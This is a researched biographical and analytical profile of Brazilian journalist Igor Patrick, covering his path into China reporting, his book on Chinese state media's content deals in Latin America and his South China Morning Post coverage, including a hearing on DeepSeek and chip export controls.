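# Igor Patrick: Career and China Reporting of a South China Morning Post Correspondent

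## From journalism school in Brazil to a China column: his own account

Igor Patrick is a Brazilian journalist who specialises in China and Chinese state media. He has written a newsletter and a column on China for Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's largest daily newspapers, and has reported from Washington for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper based in Hong Kong. He is now the SCMP's Latin America correspondent, based in Rio de Janeiro, according to *Igor Patrick*, an undated profile from the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank.

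He has a first degree in journalism from the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas) and two master's degrees from universities in Beijing. He earned one in China studies from the Yenching Academy at Peking University and one in global affairs from the Schwarzman Scholars programme at Tsinghua University.

Patrick himself is the source for most of the story of how he went from journalism school in Brazil to a China column. His fullest account is a 2024 interview with Leonardo Fidelix Lopes, a journalism student in Porto Alegre, who asked four Brazilians with experience of reporting from China the same seven questions. Lopes (2024) quotes the answers at length in his undergraduate thesis, *Jornalismo com características chinesas* ("Journalism with Chinese characteristics"). The answers are recollections, some of them of events eleven years earlier, and Lopes does not check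 them against documents. He also makes small mistakes, such as placing Tsinghua in Shanghai, though his bibliography correctly places it in Beijing.

Lopes's background chapter on foreign news relies heavily on a 2022 Tsinghua master's thesis by Igor Patrick Silva, which is Patrick's full name. So where the chapter and the interview agree about what is wrong with Brazilian coverage of China, it is to a fair extent because Patrick is the source for both.

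### How he ended up in Beijing

In 2013 Patrick was a student at PUC Minas and wanted a place on Ciência sem Fronteiras (Science without Borders), a federal scheme that paid for Brazilians to study abroad. His English test result arrived too late for the first call of the year. By the second call, the government had removed journalism from the list of eligible courses. Patrick sued and travelled to Brasília to meet ministers about it. He told Lopes that many students got to go abroad because of the lawsuit, but that he was not among them.

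That left him with a complete set of application papers and nowhere to send them. PUC Minas had exchange agreements with Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and a coordinator who had followed the dispute asked why he didn't go to China. He had never considered it, but he applied and got in. In *A Brazilian bird's-eye view*, a profile for the magazine Beijing Review, Porto (2023) dates this first stay in Beijing to 2014. Beijing Review is Chinese state media, which matters little for the date but more for the opinions Porto quotes.

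Patrick says he fell completely in love with China and came home feeling he had to do something about how little attention Brazilians paid to it. He also says China was politically very different then, and that he might be less inclined to choose the same career if he were starting now.

Back in Brazil, he was a trainee at O Estado de S. Paulo (Estadão), another large daily, and worked for HuffPost Brasil and the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. He found a way to write about China at each of them. Lopes also lists the newspapers O Globo, O Tempo and Hoje em Dia among his employers. The Wilson Center, the Washington research institute where he later wrote his book on Chinese state media, adds the magazine The Diplomat and the radio network CBN in its profile, *Igor Patrick*. Neither source gives dates for these jobs.

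In 2018, the Chinese embassy in Brazil invited him on a press trip for the fortieth anniversary of China's policy of reform and opening. Near the end of the trip, he visited his old teachers at Peking University, and one of them mentioned the Yenching Academy. The deadline was a week away. Maurício Santoro, a professor of international relations from Rio de Janeiro who was on the same trip, offered one of the letters of recommendation, and Patrick hurried to get the rest in Brazil. He had also won a place on a journalism master's in Denmark, which he gave up.

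So a trip that the Chinese state arranged helped make Patrick a China specialist. But he told Colville (2024), in *Hearts and Minds*, an interview for the China Media Project, that journalists on Chinese training programmes receive "a filtered version of what is going on".

He moved to Beijing for Yenching in 2019 and stayed seven months. He left on holiday in early 2020 and could not return after China closed its borders because of the pandemic. He does not mention Tsinghua, where Porto says he enrolled in 2021, in the passages that Lopes quotes.

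### The newsletter and the column

Patrick says that in February 2021 Folha's world editor, who had been following his work for some time, told him the paper could not wait for him to return to China because China was a gap in its coverage and it needed a specialist. He started a blog and a newsletter, both called "China, Terra do Meio" (roughly "China, the Middle Land"). Folha later dropped the blog and kept the newsletter.

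Two years later, in early 2023, Folha asked Patrick to take over its column on China. The previous columnist, Tatiana Prazeres, was a Brazilian trade expert who had held a fellowship at a university in Beijing. She had to give up the column when she became Brazil's national secretary of foreign trade, because Folha does not let its columnists hold government posts.

Patrick's dates conflict with those published elsewhere. The Wilson Center says he has covered Chinese affairs weekly for Folha since 2020, and the Inter-American Dialogue says he has written a column there since 2020. The two profiles are probably not independent, since whole sentences are nearly identical, and someone seems to have shortened "covered Chinese affairs" to "authors a column". Patrick's date for the column is much more likely to be right, because it is tied to when Prazeres left for the government. The newsletter's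 start date is harder to settle. Porto wrote in December 2023 that it had run for three years, which would fit a start in late 2020 or, with a little rounding, February 2021. Patrick may also have written for Folha in 2020 before he had a regular slot, though he does not mention this to Lopes.

### Observa China, a podcast and an unconfirmed book

In January 2020, around the time the border closed, a group of young professionals and students founded Observa China, a network that aims to improve Portuguese-language debate about China. It works almost entirely online and takes no institutional positions on politics. *Observa China*, an entry in On Think Tanks' directory of policy institutes, lists Patrick as one of seven founders, and in 2024 Lopes described him as the network's head of communications.

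Its most concrete contribution to journalism was a free online course at the end of 2023, "Covering China: Tools for the Brazilian Press". Porto describes six seminars over two days for 20 Brazilian journalists, taught by Brazilian specialists, on trade, investment, energy, the environment and international cooperation. That is a small number, but Patrick thinks only a handful of Brazilian journalists can really communicate in Mandarin.

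He also presented Pagode Chinês, a podcast on China. The name plays on *pagode*, which in Brazil means both a pagoda and a style of samba.

Patrick may also have written an earlier book, *Aquilo que Resta de Nós* ("What Is Left of Us", 2017), about women in Haiti who survived sexual abuse by United Nations peacekeepers. Wikipedia's draft entry *Igor Patrick* credits him with the book and with a human rights prize for it from the Brazilian bar association, but a Wikipedia reviewer declined the draft in February 2025 for lack of independent sources. Lopes, Porto, the Wilson Center and the Inter-American Dialogue mention neither the book nor the prize, and both remain unconfirmed.

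### Whose China do Brazilians read about?

Patrick told Lopes that when Brazilian outlets take China seriously, they present it as a danger, with Xi Jinping as the great dictator. He himself calls China a dictatorship and Xi a dictator, and he grants that the country is to some extent a threat to the rich countries of the north. But he objects that Brazil's business with China is different. China buys about 70% of the soya and 63% of the iron ore that Brazil exports, according to the 2023 figures that Lopes cites. A newsroom that will not pay for its own reporting on China ends up adopting the priorities of newsrooms that do.

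He made the same case to Porto, saying that Brazilian outlets reproduce the agendas of The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and the Financial Times. At a national meeting of Brazilian China scholars, he asked who was satisfied with the country's China news, and nobody raised a hand, though specialists were unlikely to be satisfied. "We don't need to love or hate China," he told Porto, arguing that Brazilians need a view of their own.

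Beijing Review gives only part of Patrick's opinion. It includes his criticism of the American and British press, but not the word "dictatorship", which he used freely with Lopes the following year. Perhaps he was more careful with a Chinese state magazine, or perhaps Porto or the editors were.

In his 2022 thesis, as Lopes quotes it, Patrick puts much of the blame on the economics of news agencies such as Reuters. An agency sells one story to dozens of outlets with different politics, so it keeps the story short, neutral and shallow. Poorer countries depend on agency copy because they cannot afford many correspondents. But Patrick also writes that this copy is often biased and serves established interests, which seems to conflict with calling it neutral. The obvious explanation is that the bias lies in which events the agencies cover. Patrick does not say this explicitly in the passages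 Lopes uses, although Lopes takes a similar point from another scholar.

Others share Patrick's main complaint. All four of Lopes's interviewees call Brazilian coverage of China insufficient. Nelson de Sá, Folha's correspondent in Beijing, says it follows the Western agencies, especially Reuters, in both its choice of stories and its narrative. Cláudia Trevisan, who reported from Beijing for Folha and then Estadão between 2004 and 2013, thinks hostility between Washington and Beijing contaminates the coverage.

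Patrick's second complaint is about Brazilian editors' own choices rather than the influence of foreign agencies. For years, he says, editors accepted China stories only if they were bizarre and rejected more serious ones as of no interest to the audience. He thinks television still works this way. Since the pandemic, he says, newspapers have begun to treat China as a subject that affects Brazil's domestic politics, and they publish much more about it. In his own pieces for Brazilian readers, he tries to interview both a Chinese professor and a Brazilian academic.

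### Money, visas and language

Patrick told Colville that Brazil has so few reporters in China mainly because of the cost. China requires a foreign outlet to have a physical bureau. The authorities sometimes let a correspondent register a home as the office, but then any police raid will be on the home. Hiring local freelancers is illegal, so a reporter who needs help with the local dialect on a single trip to Yunnan, in the south-west, must take on a permanent news assistant. Patrick thinks visa limits on journalists from rich countries are mostly political, while outlets from poorer countries cannot afford the process.

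Trevisan disagrees. She told Lopes that keeping a correspondent in China costs no more than in New York, London or Paris, and that Brazilian papers could manage it if they wanted to. She thinks editors follow their readers, who travel to New York and watch American and European films. Both could be right about the costs. A newspaper that can afford one or two foreign posts will send people where its readers' interest is, and the Chinese rules Patrick lists give it another reason to stay away. But Trevisan's account suggests that cheaper bureaus alone would not bring many Brazilian journalists to Beijing.

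His claim that visas are increasingly difficult to get seems to be the weakest of his reasons, at least for Brazilians. De Sá had gone through the process only months before he spoke to Lopes. He got his journalist's visa quickly, with help from the Chinese consulate in São Paulo, and his residence permit took a month.

Patrick is the only one of the four who can conduct an interview in Mandarin. He calls learning the language a lifelong commitment and admits that his own Mandarin has gone rusty. He thinks anyone who wants to report from China should be able to hold a conversation in it. De Sá gets by on the street with translation apps and the help of Chinese people who speak English, but he says this allows only "basic interviews".

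Patrick used a line from Xi's 1 July 2021 speech for the Communist Party's centenary to show what reporters miss without Mandarin. As he remembered it, headlines worldwide had Xi saying that anyone who dared to challenge China would have his skull crushed and his blood would run down the Great Wall, or "something like that". He said people who knew Mandarin would have recognised the words of Sun Wukong, the Monkey King, in the classical novel *Journey to the West*.

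The sources only partly support this. The official text, Xi's *Speech at the Ceremony Marking the Centenary of the Communist Party* (2021), is much milder in English than in Chinese. In the English, would-be bullies of China are "on a collision course with a great wall of steel", wording that Zhang (2021) used in *China to keep working with all peace-loving nations* for the state-run China Daily. In the Chinese, they end up *tóupò xuèliú* (头破血流), literally "head broken, blood flowing". The China Project's *China's rise is 'unstoppable,' Xi declares in Tiananmen speech marking 100th anniversary* explains this as an idiom for a violent battering and utter defeat, and calls the official translation anodyne.

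Patrick is right that Xi was using a figure of speech, and that a reader who takes it literally will misjudge it. But the Chinese phrase is violent, and the official translators toned it down. The bloody version didn't depend on ignorance of Mandarin either. Shi used it in *Communist Party centenary*, written for the SCMP, a Hong Kong paper with many Chinese speakers, under a headline about foreign powers with "heads cracked and bleeding". Patrick's own paraphrase is gorier. Patrick is also the only source for the link to the Monkey King, as The China Project treats the phrase as a plain idiom and mentions no novel.

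### Reporting under watch

Patrick wrote from China without a journalist's visa, which made him cautious. He says the Chinese embassy in Brazil compiles a daily digest of what the Brazilian press publishes and sends it to Beijing. He assumed that the Foreign Ministry knew what he was writing and could hurt him if it wished, though he does not say that it ever tried.

His examples of outright harassment are second-hand. The most detailed comes from a former O Globo correspondent, who told him she had travelled to Guangzhou to interview a government press officer and had sent her questions ahead, as officials there expect. One question annoyed the officer anyway, and he threw her out. A policeman was waiting at her hotel to tell her she must return to Beijing at once, for her own safety.

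Others in the thesis had trouble themselves. During the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, local police held Gilberto Scofield Júnior, then O Globo's correspondent, for about six hours. Trevisan recalls a village party secretary who sat down at her table to find out why she was there, but she always got her stories done. De Sá reports no serious pressure. Patrick thinks Brazilians have it easier than Americans or Europeans because Brazil never humiliated China and China poses no geopolitical threat to Brazil.

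Most of all, he misses talking to strangers. At least once a week, he took the metro to a random *hutong* (one of Beijing's old alleyways) and chatted until his head hurt from speaking Chinese all day.

He expects conditions to get worse. Xi has made it clear that he dislikes a free press, Patrick told Lopes, and the state is bringing down an "iron fist" on independent journalism. Outlets that cannot get people into China move them to Taiwan or South Korea, and he believes that anyone who covers China from Taiwan will get a distorted picture. (He had visited Taiwan for the first time about two weeks before the interview.)

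Lopes contrasts Patrick's view with de Sá's. De Sá thinks closer trade between Brazil and China may be improving Brazilian coverage, with a growing number of reporters making the trip. He had been in Beijing for only three months, and Lopes paraphrases this view rather than quoting him. Patrick is also talking about how China treats journalists, while de Sá is talking about how much Brazilians publish, which Patrick agrees is improving. Both trends could continue for some time.

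The number of resident correspondents slightly supports de Sá's account. Global Voices' *How the lack of Brazilian correspondents in China affects perceptions of both* (2021) reports that in June 2021 Marcelo Ninio of O Globo was the only accredited Brazilian correspondent in China, and the only South American one. By the spring of 2024 there were two, and de Sá was the second.

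## Research on Chinese state media in Latin America

Few Latin American newsrooms can afford a reporter in China, and Patrick studies what they publish in place of their own reporting from there. In *Hearts & Minds, Votes & Contracts*, Patrick (2024) concludes that Chinese state media have had little success winning over Latin Americans through their own channels and now work mainly through newspapers and broadcasters that people in the region already trust.

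He wrote the book during nearly a year at the Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute on China and the United States. The Wilson Center (2024) published it and supported the research, as did the Stephen A. Schwarzman Education Foundation. The US Congress chartered the center in 1968, and the secretary of state had a seat on its board when the book came out. The center says its authors' opinions are their own, and Patrick writes that the aim should not be to put Washington's narratives into the Latin American press. But his first recommendation is that rich Western democracies pay to train Latin American journalists in Chinese affairs, since at present only Beijing does. This could also reasonably concern readers who worry about foreign governments paying for journalism.

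The research ran from November 2021 to October 2023 and covered the region's five largest economies: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. Patrick reviewed the literature on Chinese media, interviewed journalists, academics, politicians and business people, and audited four Facebook pages. He thanks 18 interviewees by name and says he cannot name them all. He did not systematically sample what the newspapers published about China, which limits what he can show about its effects. The book is also loosely edited, which matters because people will quote its figures. For example, it gives both 2004 and 2010 as the year China Radio International bought a station in Tijuana.

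### How the sharing agreements work

China's Spanish-language television channel, CGTN Español, has never had much of an audience. Pablo Morales, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, showed its reports to students in Mexico and Argentina. Most found the channel less reliable than its Russian and Iranian rivals, and some disliked its "neutral" Spanish accent, which reminded them of American broadcasters.

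Local partners solve this problem. In November 2016, the Chinese government flew more than 80 Latin American media professionals to a summit in Santiago, where Xi Jinping spoke. Lu Xinning, deputy editor-in-chief of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, complained there that the region's outlets relied on the Associated Press and the Spanish agency EFE for news of China. She offered them a service of People's Daily stories chosen for each client.

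In a typical content-sharing agreement, each side lets the other republish its material. Executives and journalists told Patrick that the Latin American partner must use a minimum amount of Chinese material each month, and that in some deals the Chinese side also pays for space or airtime.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua offered the Chilean business magazine América Economía free use of everything it produced if the magazine republished at least five articles in full. The magazine was losing money and had dropped some of its more expensive Western news agencies. It later laid off all its Asia reporters except Gwendolyn Ledger, who told Patrick she has no time to edit the Xinhua copy. Most of the articles she takes are not about China, and she thinks Xinhua is often as good as the Western agencies when Beijing's main interests are not involved.

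Patrick also obtained and translated a 2016 contract between Xinhua and Brazil's public broadcaster, EBC. It involves no payment and sets no monthly minimum, so either terms vary or the quotas are informal. Each side must name the other as the source of its news and may edit that news if the changes do not alter "the intention of the reports".

That last clause complicates Patrick's complaint that audiences don't know where the material comes from. Under this contract, at least, an unlabelled Xinhua story would be the Brazilian partner's fault. Ledger says Xinhua wanted only a credit from her. Caracol, a Colombian television network that has used Chinese state footage since 2011, seems to make the source clear enough. When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, its presenters introduced a CGTN report as the Chinese government's position and then a Voice of America report as the American view.

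### Pages that look like news

Paid pages are harder to recognise. Since 2019, the Mexican newspaper Reforma has sold the People's Daily a monthly page and a section of its website. Emilia Martinez, who edits Reforma's international news, told Patrick that the marketing department runs the deal. The page often just appears in her system at about six in the evening, and she can neither change nor reject it. It looks much like her own pages and is not marked as sponsored.

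The price is less certain. In the book, Martinez estimates that Reforma gets about 200,000 pesos (US$11,000) a page. Patrick told Colville the figure was about 20,000 pesos (US$1,227), a tenth of Martinez's estimate. He probably dropped a zero, because he then called it a huge sum that apparently pays many reporters' salaries, though even US$11,000 a month would not pay very many.

Other papers label such material inconsistently. El Universal, also in Mexico, published at least two CGTN stories under its own newsroom's byline. In March 2023, the Colombian daily El Tiempo ran a Xinhua article word for word as ordinary news, while Clarín in Argentina and El Mercurio in Chile marked the same article as sponsored by Xinhua.

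Patrick told Colville that some Argentine newspapers have "completely sold their China section to a state media outlet". The Argentine cases in the book are milder. Diario Uno gives a section of its website to China Watch, a supplement from the state-run China Daily. Clarín puts its own reporters' stories about the Chinese Communist Party on the same topic page as articles sponsored by the Chinese embassy or state media. His clearest example of a paper handing over its China coverage is Brazil's Diário de Pernambuco, which publishes almost nothing of its own on China and fills its China page with stories from Xinhua and China Radio International.

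### Reporters with followings of their own

China Media Group, the state company that runs CGTN and China Radio International, employs many reporters who speak Spanish or Portuguese. According to Patrick, it has promoted them as social media personalities since 2020. They begin by posting about food, travel and daily life, and some later add posts on Taiwan or Xinjiang, the region where China is accused of persecuting the Uyghur minority.

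The most popular of the four he studied is Luana Xing, who posts in Brazilian Portuguese. Her page had 1.6 million likes in May 2023, and Patrick told Colville in 2024 that she had 1.8 million Facebook followers. He could not verify how many were real, because Facebook's owner, Meta, does not give independent researchers the data. Even if only a tenth were real, he said, a huge number of people would see her posts every day.

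His own audit gives reasons to doubt that. The page doubled in size in one week in autumn 2021, which he considers typical of bought followers. Its interaction rate (reactions, comments and shares per post, relative to the size of the page) was 0.13%, or at most about 2,000 interactions per post, compared with 2% to 4% for the other three pages.

Patrick also writes that none of the pages' few advertising campaigns coincided with their growth spurts. That is not quite right for Xing, according to his own dates. Her page grew fast from 24 October to 18 December 2021, and she ran advertisements for about five of those eight weeks. But none ran in the week the page doubled, so his suspicion still seems reasonable.

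Xing told her followers that the page was hers alone. When Patrick asked for an interview, she said she needed clearance from her bosses at China Media Group, and after 11 days she replied that she did not know how to answer his questions. Facebook listed 14 administrators for her page, nine of them in China, which suggests a team but does not identify their employer. Patrick therefore slightly overstated his evidence when he told Colville that Facebook's advertising records show state media managing the page.

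### Trips that lead to contracts

At the Santiago summit, Xi promised to train 500 Latin American and Caribbean media professionals over five years. The courses that followed have no clear application process, and Chinese embassies choose whom to invite. Some participants told Patrick that the local Chinese embassy wanted respected journalists of any political opinion, while others said that embassies in some places invited only sympathisers. Participants study Chinese and attend official briefings, and CGTN and China Radio International film them for their programmes.

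Patrick thinks these trips often lead to business. His best example is Radio Cooperativa, a leading Chilean station. Its marketing coordinator, Fabián Pizarro, went to a broadcasting seminar in Beijing in May 2019, where a China Radio International journalist approached him about a joint project. The result was *Efecto China* ("China Effect"), a five-part series that later became a regular programme with its own website.

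Patrick told Colville that the programmes appeared "suddenly" after the trip. But the book describes the station running a Mandarin contest from 2015 with a Confucius Institute, one of China's state-backed language centres. The relationship was already four years old when the trip produced a new contract.

He also told Colville that a journalist at a small Mexican television station began to defend China after returning from a training course, and that the station's owner later went to China and secured a deal worth millions of dollars. Patrick called such cases very common, but the book describes none on that scale. It mentions that Canal 6, a small Mexican station, signed with CGTN Español in 2022, but it doesn't mention a training course or payment. Canal 6 may not be the station Patrick described to Colville.

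### Does the money discourage reporting?

Patrick told Colville his main worry is that the agreements make it harder for Latin American outlets to examine how Chinese money affects their own countries. He argues that a newspaper that depends on Chinese payments will be less inclined to investigate a faulty Chinese infrastructure project. He is less concerned about what Chinese state media publish on human rights or political systems.

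Patrick is most emphatic about Argentina, where he says papers on both sides of politics used to be very critical of China but stopped once they signed agreements. In 2014, La Nación attacked a Chinese space station in Patagonia as a loss of sovereignty, and in June 2015 it signed a deal with the People's Daily. Patrick relies on the Spanish journalist Juan Pablo Cardenal for what happened afterwards. Cardenal wrote in 2018 that critical articles in La Nación had become rarer.

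Politics may also explain the change. La Nación and Clarín were in a bitter fight with President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner over a law to break up media companies. Her government had made the agreements with China, so criticising the space station was also a way to criticise her. She left office at the end of 2015. Clarín was still investigating the station in February 2019, when it published secret documents about it, but that was before the sponsored supplements Patrick describes. This evidence does not establish whether the money affected the coverage.

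The Argentine business daily El Cronista receives the Chinese supplement free of charge. Its director of journalism, Hernán de Goñi, told Patrick that the shareholders wanted it because it might give them access to Chinese businessmen. One shareholder, José Luis Manzano, has interests in oil, gas and mining. If owners hope for Chinese investment, their newspapers have a reason to be careful in covering China, whether or not anyone pays them to print Chinese content.

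The best evidence of a change in coverage comes from Brazil, and it is the work of Morales and Paulo Menechelli of the University of Brasília. They compared China reports on Grupo Band, a large Brazilian broadcaster, with those of five competitors between November 2019 and December 2021. After Band launched *Mundo China* ("China World"), a news segment it makes with China Media Group, its negative reports fell by 15.2% and its positive ones rose by 6.3%. Even without the segment itself, 57.1% of Band's China reports were positive and 14.8% negative. (Menechelli founded Observa China with Patrick and others and wrote the book's afterword, and Morales is one of its interviewees, so they are hardly strangers to the author.)

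Band's director of journalism, André Basbaum, admitted to Patrick that there had been a shift but denied that the partnership caused it. He said Band was reacting to President Jair Bolsonaro's hostility towards China, Brazil's largest trading partner. Band's owners also have agricultural businesses and know people in Chinese agribusiness. The comparison with other channels can show that Band was different, but not which of these reasons explains the difference.

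Patrick's interviews give weaker support than his summary suggests for the claim that agreements in Mexico have influenced editorial positions on sensitive subjects. Martinez told him that the Chinese embassy complains when Reforma criticises Beijing around the day the paid page appears, and that the paper usually offers to print a reply. According to a source inside the paper, a director tried to stop a story she was working on about an alleged visit to Xinjiang by a Mexican ambassador, Francisca Mendez Escobar, on the grounds that nobody in Mexico cared about "the human rights of Muslims". Reforma published the story, and Patrick could not establish whether the contract had anything to do with the director's attempt to stop it.

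In Chile, La Tercera ran 63 articles in a paid partnership with China Media Group in 2020. It has continued to report on Xinjiang and problems with Chinese infrastructure projects in Latin America. Fernando Fuentes, its international editor, expected the embassy to complain about one such article, but it never called. Someone close to the embassy told Ledger, at América Economía, that she might lose interviews because of her stories about Taiwan, but she kept writing them.

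Editors are reliable sources on who controls a page and whether the embassy calls, but much less reliable on self-censorship. They have little to remember about a story nobody proposed, and an editor whose paper takes Chinese money has a reason to say it makes no difference. A proper test would compare how papers with and without Chinese contracts covered the same mines, dams and railways, before and after the contracts began. Morales and Menechelli come closest, but they measured the tone of China news in general.

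Patrick's own newspaper, Folha, also takes Chinese money. He reports in the book that China Daily made paid content agreements with Folha between 2016 and 2020. He told Colville that in March 2024 Folha ran two pages praising Xi, right after the front page, that looked like its normal journalism. Readers asked online why it was publishing this. Patrick deserves credit for raising it. He also judges that such deals have not noticeably changed how Folha, O Globo or Correio Braziliense report on China. In Folha's case, he is assessing a paper that publishes him, though its plan to post a correspondent to Taiwan supports his view.

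### What audiences make of it

Patrick told Colville that stories would lose much of their credibility if people knew they came from China, but his own experiment suggests otherwise. For his master's thesis at Peking University, he showed viewers the trailer for a CGTN documentary about Wuhan that the Brazilian news channel Globo News had broadcast in March 2020. At first, 56% considered the film reliable or highly reliable. When he told them that Chinese state media had made it, about 30% trusted it less, 56% did not change their minds and 15% trusted it more. In the book, he does not give the number of participants, and a documentary about hospital workers is easier to trust than an article about Xinjiang.

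In the Wilson Center book, Patrick summarises an experiment by Daniel Mattingly and colleagues as evidence that the message itself can persuade. They showed 6,276 people in 19 countries videos from CGTN, the US State Department, both or neither. Support for China's economic model rose from 16% to 54% among those who saw the Chinese videos, and people who saw both sides also moved towards China. The sample included all of Patrick's five countries except Brazil.

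But these people watched because researchers had asked them to. The experiment cannot show how many of Reforma's readers look at the People's Daily page, or whether the effect would last. In Colombia, after ten years of Chinese footage on Caracol, a 2021 survey found that 35% of people trusted the Chinese government and 60% trusted the American one. The footage may have made little difference, or trust in the Chinese government might have been even lower without it.

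Patrick wants clear labels on this material and contracts that let editors refuse it, but he does not propose a ban. He told Colville that China does not necessarily threaten Latin America as it might Europe or the United States, and that it is more willing than the West to build infrastructure that improves people's lives. He also insists that the Chinese have a right to their own voice.

His example is Olivia Yang, a CGTN reporter who started a Portuguese-language page in 2020. She never paid for advertising, and her page grew fastest after two of her videos went viral, so he thinks her following is genuine. Yang told him that her audiences in Africa and Brazil judged her by the quality of her work, while Americans assumed the government had ordered every word.

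## Reporting for the South China Morning Post

Patrick has worked for the SCMP since 2023, first as a correspondent in Washington and now covering Latin America from Rio de Janeiro. His book on Chinese state media came out while he was writing for the paper, whose owner is the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

### From Washington to Rio de Janeiro

The starting year comes from the declined Wikipedia draft, a weak source, but the year fits the other dates. Patrick finished the research for his book in October 2023, and that December Porto described him as the paper's US correspondent, based in Washington. The Wilson Center is also in Washington, so he may not have had to move for the job.

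In April 2025, the SCMP was still using the byline "Igor Patrick in Washington". By August 2026, the Inter-American Dialogue described him as being in Rio. The date of the move is unknown. The South China Morning Post's *House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (US)* is a running list of articles related to the congressional committee on competition with China. It has 14 articles from December 2025 to April 2026, and none carries Patrick's name. He may have left Washington by the end of 2025, or he may still have been there while colleagues covered the committee.

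Even in Washington, he was known for his work on Latin America. In March 2024, the Association of Foreign Press Correspondents in the USA published an interview with him on its website, Foreign Press USA, which praised his "insightful coverage focusing on China and its implications for Latin America". The praise may have come from a colleague. Khushboo Razdan's name appears on this interview and on one with another Brazilian journalist two weeks later, so she was probably the interviewer, and she was reporting for the SCMP by December 2025, if not earlier.

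### "More critical" after the move

In his 2024 interviews, Patrick described Washington as an echo chamber on China. He said his editor at Folha had found him more critical of China since he moved to Washington. He also said he was freer there than in China.

The echo chamber may explain why his editor found him more critical, but so may the freedom. A writer who no longer worries about getting back into Beijing can publish criticism he previously kept to himself. Patrick had also just finished his research on Chinese state media, which could have made him more critical. This is one editor's impression, as reported by Patrick himself.

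His research also brought him into contact with the US government. The Wikipedia draft lists the US Advisory Commission on Public Diplomacy among the bodies that have featured his insights, and links to the minutes of the commission's January 2025 meeting. The commission reviews how the government communicates with people abroad. The draft also lists an event at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies.

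### A hearing about DeepSeek

Patrick's April 2025 article *US must boost AI funding to vie with China* is a short report on a hearing of the House of Representatives' subcommittee on research and technology. The witnesses discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company that had built a powerful model at low cost. Members of Congress don't have to agree on anything at a hearing, so "the US Congress heard" in a report's first sentence means only that at least one witness made the argument.

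Much of the argument was about US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Developers need thousands of these chips to train the largest models, and American companies design the best chips. The US government hopes to slow Chinese developers by leaving them with fewer or weaker chips.

DeepSeek's success does not prove that the controls are useless, though it seemed to weaken the case for them because the company had used far less computing power than OpenAI or Meta. A company that does this well with limited chips would presumably do even better with more.

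Patrick opens with the broadest claim, which he attributes to the hearing as a whole, that export controls alone will not keep America ahead and that Washington must spend more on AI. He then reports a warning from unnamed witnesses that China's cheap AI could soon shift the balance of technological and economic power. After a sentence of background on the chip restrictions, he names his first witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Thierer said the controls had had some impact but "do not solve the underlying problem".

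Thierer's claim is milder than the opening. He grants that the controls have worked to some extent, and he does not mention funding in that quotation. Patrick's vaguest attribution is in the background sentence, where he writes that "many analysts" consider the controls insufficient. These analysts could include people who want much tighter controls and people who would rather put the effort into American research, and the two groups would give Congress very different advice.

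Patrick also describes the witnesses as warning about "Beijing's ability" to develop advanced AI cheaply, although DeepSeek is a private company. The SCMP repeats the phrase beneath the headline without mentioning the witnesses, so it looks like the paper's own judgement there. Editors usually write that line, so it may not be Patrick's.

DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of less than US$6 million covered only the final training run of one model, not the earlier research and experiments. In March 2026, Patrick's colleague Mark Magnier applied similar scrutiny to a House committee report that accused China of manipulating its position at the United Nations. According to the summary in the South China Morning Post list, he pointed out that the committee had not explained how China's behaviour differed from that of most countries.

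The article is not evidence that Patrick wants more AI spending. The SCMP often puts the witnesses' most striking claim first when it reports on Congress. Patrick's headline ends with "House hears", and three of his colleagues' headlines from April 2026 end with "Congress told", "House committee told" and "congressional hearing told". Patrick is not known to have published a view of his own on AI or chip controls.

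The US still restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump signed a defence bill that would also restrict American investment in Chinese technology. Lucy Quaggin reported for the South China Morning Post that one speaker at a congressional hearing in April 2026 called China "dependent on our tech stack" for its AI development. If the speaker is right, the controls matter more than the opening of Patrick's article suggests.

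### Latin America, when China is involved

On 12 May 2026, Patrick reported on a dispute between China and Paraguay, the only South American country that has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. President Santiago Peña had just spent four days in Taiwan. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, condemned the trip and urged Paraguay to "change course at an early date". Beijing called Paraguay's leaders willing "chess pieces" for supporters of Taiwanese independence.

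The article appears in the South China Morning Post's *Americas*, a running list of the paper's stories on the region. Patrick complains that Brazilian newspapers rely on Western news agencies to cover China, but the SCMP seems to do much the same with Latin America. Of the 14 newest items on the list on 18 May 2026, nine came from Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press or Reuters, and three were opinion columns. The other two were bylined news reports, one by Patrick and one by Teresa Elena Frontado on American aid to Cuba, which Trump planned to discuss with Xi Jinping.

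In only about a week of coverage, the SCMP used its own writers for stories involving China and news agencies for almost everything else, including Peru's presidential election and an arrest warrant for Bolivia's former president Evo Morales. This is a sensible way for a Hong Kong newspaper to use a small number of reporters. Its readers in Hong Kong therefore get news about Peru from Reuters, much as readers in São Paulo do for news about Beijing.

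Patrick's articles on DeepSeek and Paraguay fit the Wikipedia draft's description of him as covering China's global strategy and its relations with the United States and Latin America. Two articles are too few to show how he divides his time between these subjects. They are also a poor test of his habit of pairing Chinese and Brazilian academics in pieces for Brazilian readers, because both are English-language news reports about public statements, by American witnesses in one and Chinese officials in the other.

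### Alibaba's newspaper

The Australian-born revolutionary Tse Tsan-tai and the British journalist Alfred Cunningham founded the SCMP in 1903. Alibaba Group now owns it, according to *The South China Morning Post*, an undated profile from Small Wars Journal. Alibaba is not part of the Chinese state, so the SCMP is not state media, unlike Xinhua and CGTN. But Alibaba does most of its business in China and needs the government's goodwill, so critics worry that it will not let the paper report freely.

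Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, answered this criticism when the company bought the paper about a decade ago. Knowledge's *South China Morning Post*, apparently a copy of the newspaper's Wikipedia entry, quotes him as saying the fear "reflects a bias of its own". He argued that Western news organisations see everything in China through the fact that it is a communist state, and that the world needs a "plurality of views". That is a reasonable argument for another kind of newspaper, but it does not explain what would protect the SCMP's journalists if a story angered Beijing. Tsai was also speaking for the owner, not the newsroom.

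Alibaba, the paper's owner, also has a direct interest in some of what Patrick has covered. It develops its own AI models and would benefit if Chinese companies could buy American chips more easily, so an article that opens with the limits of export controls suits it. There is no sign that Alibaba influenced the article, and many Americans with no connection to the company were making the same argument, but it would help readers to know about the interest.

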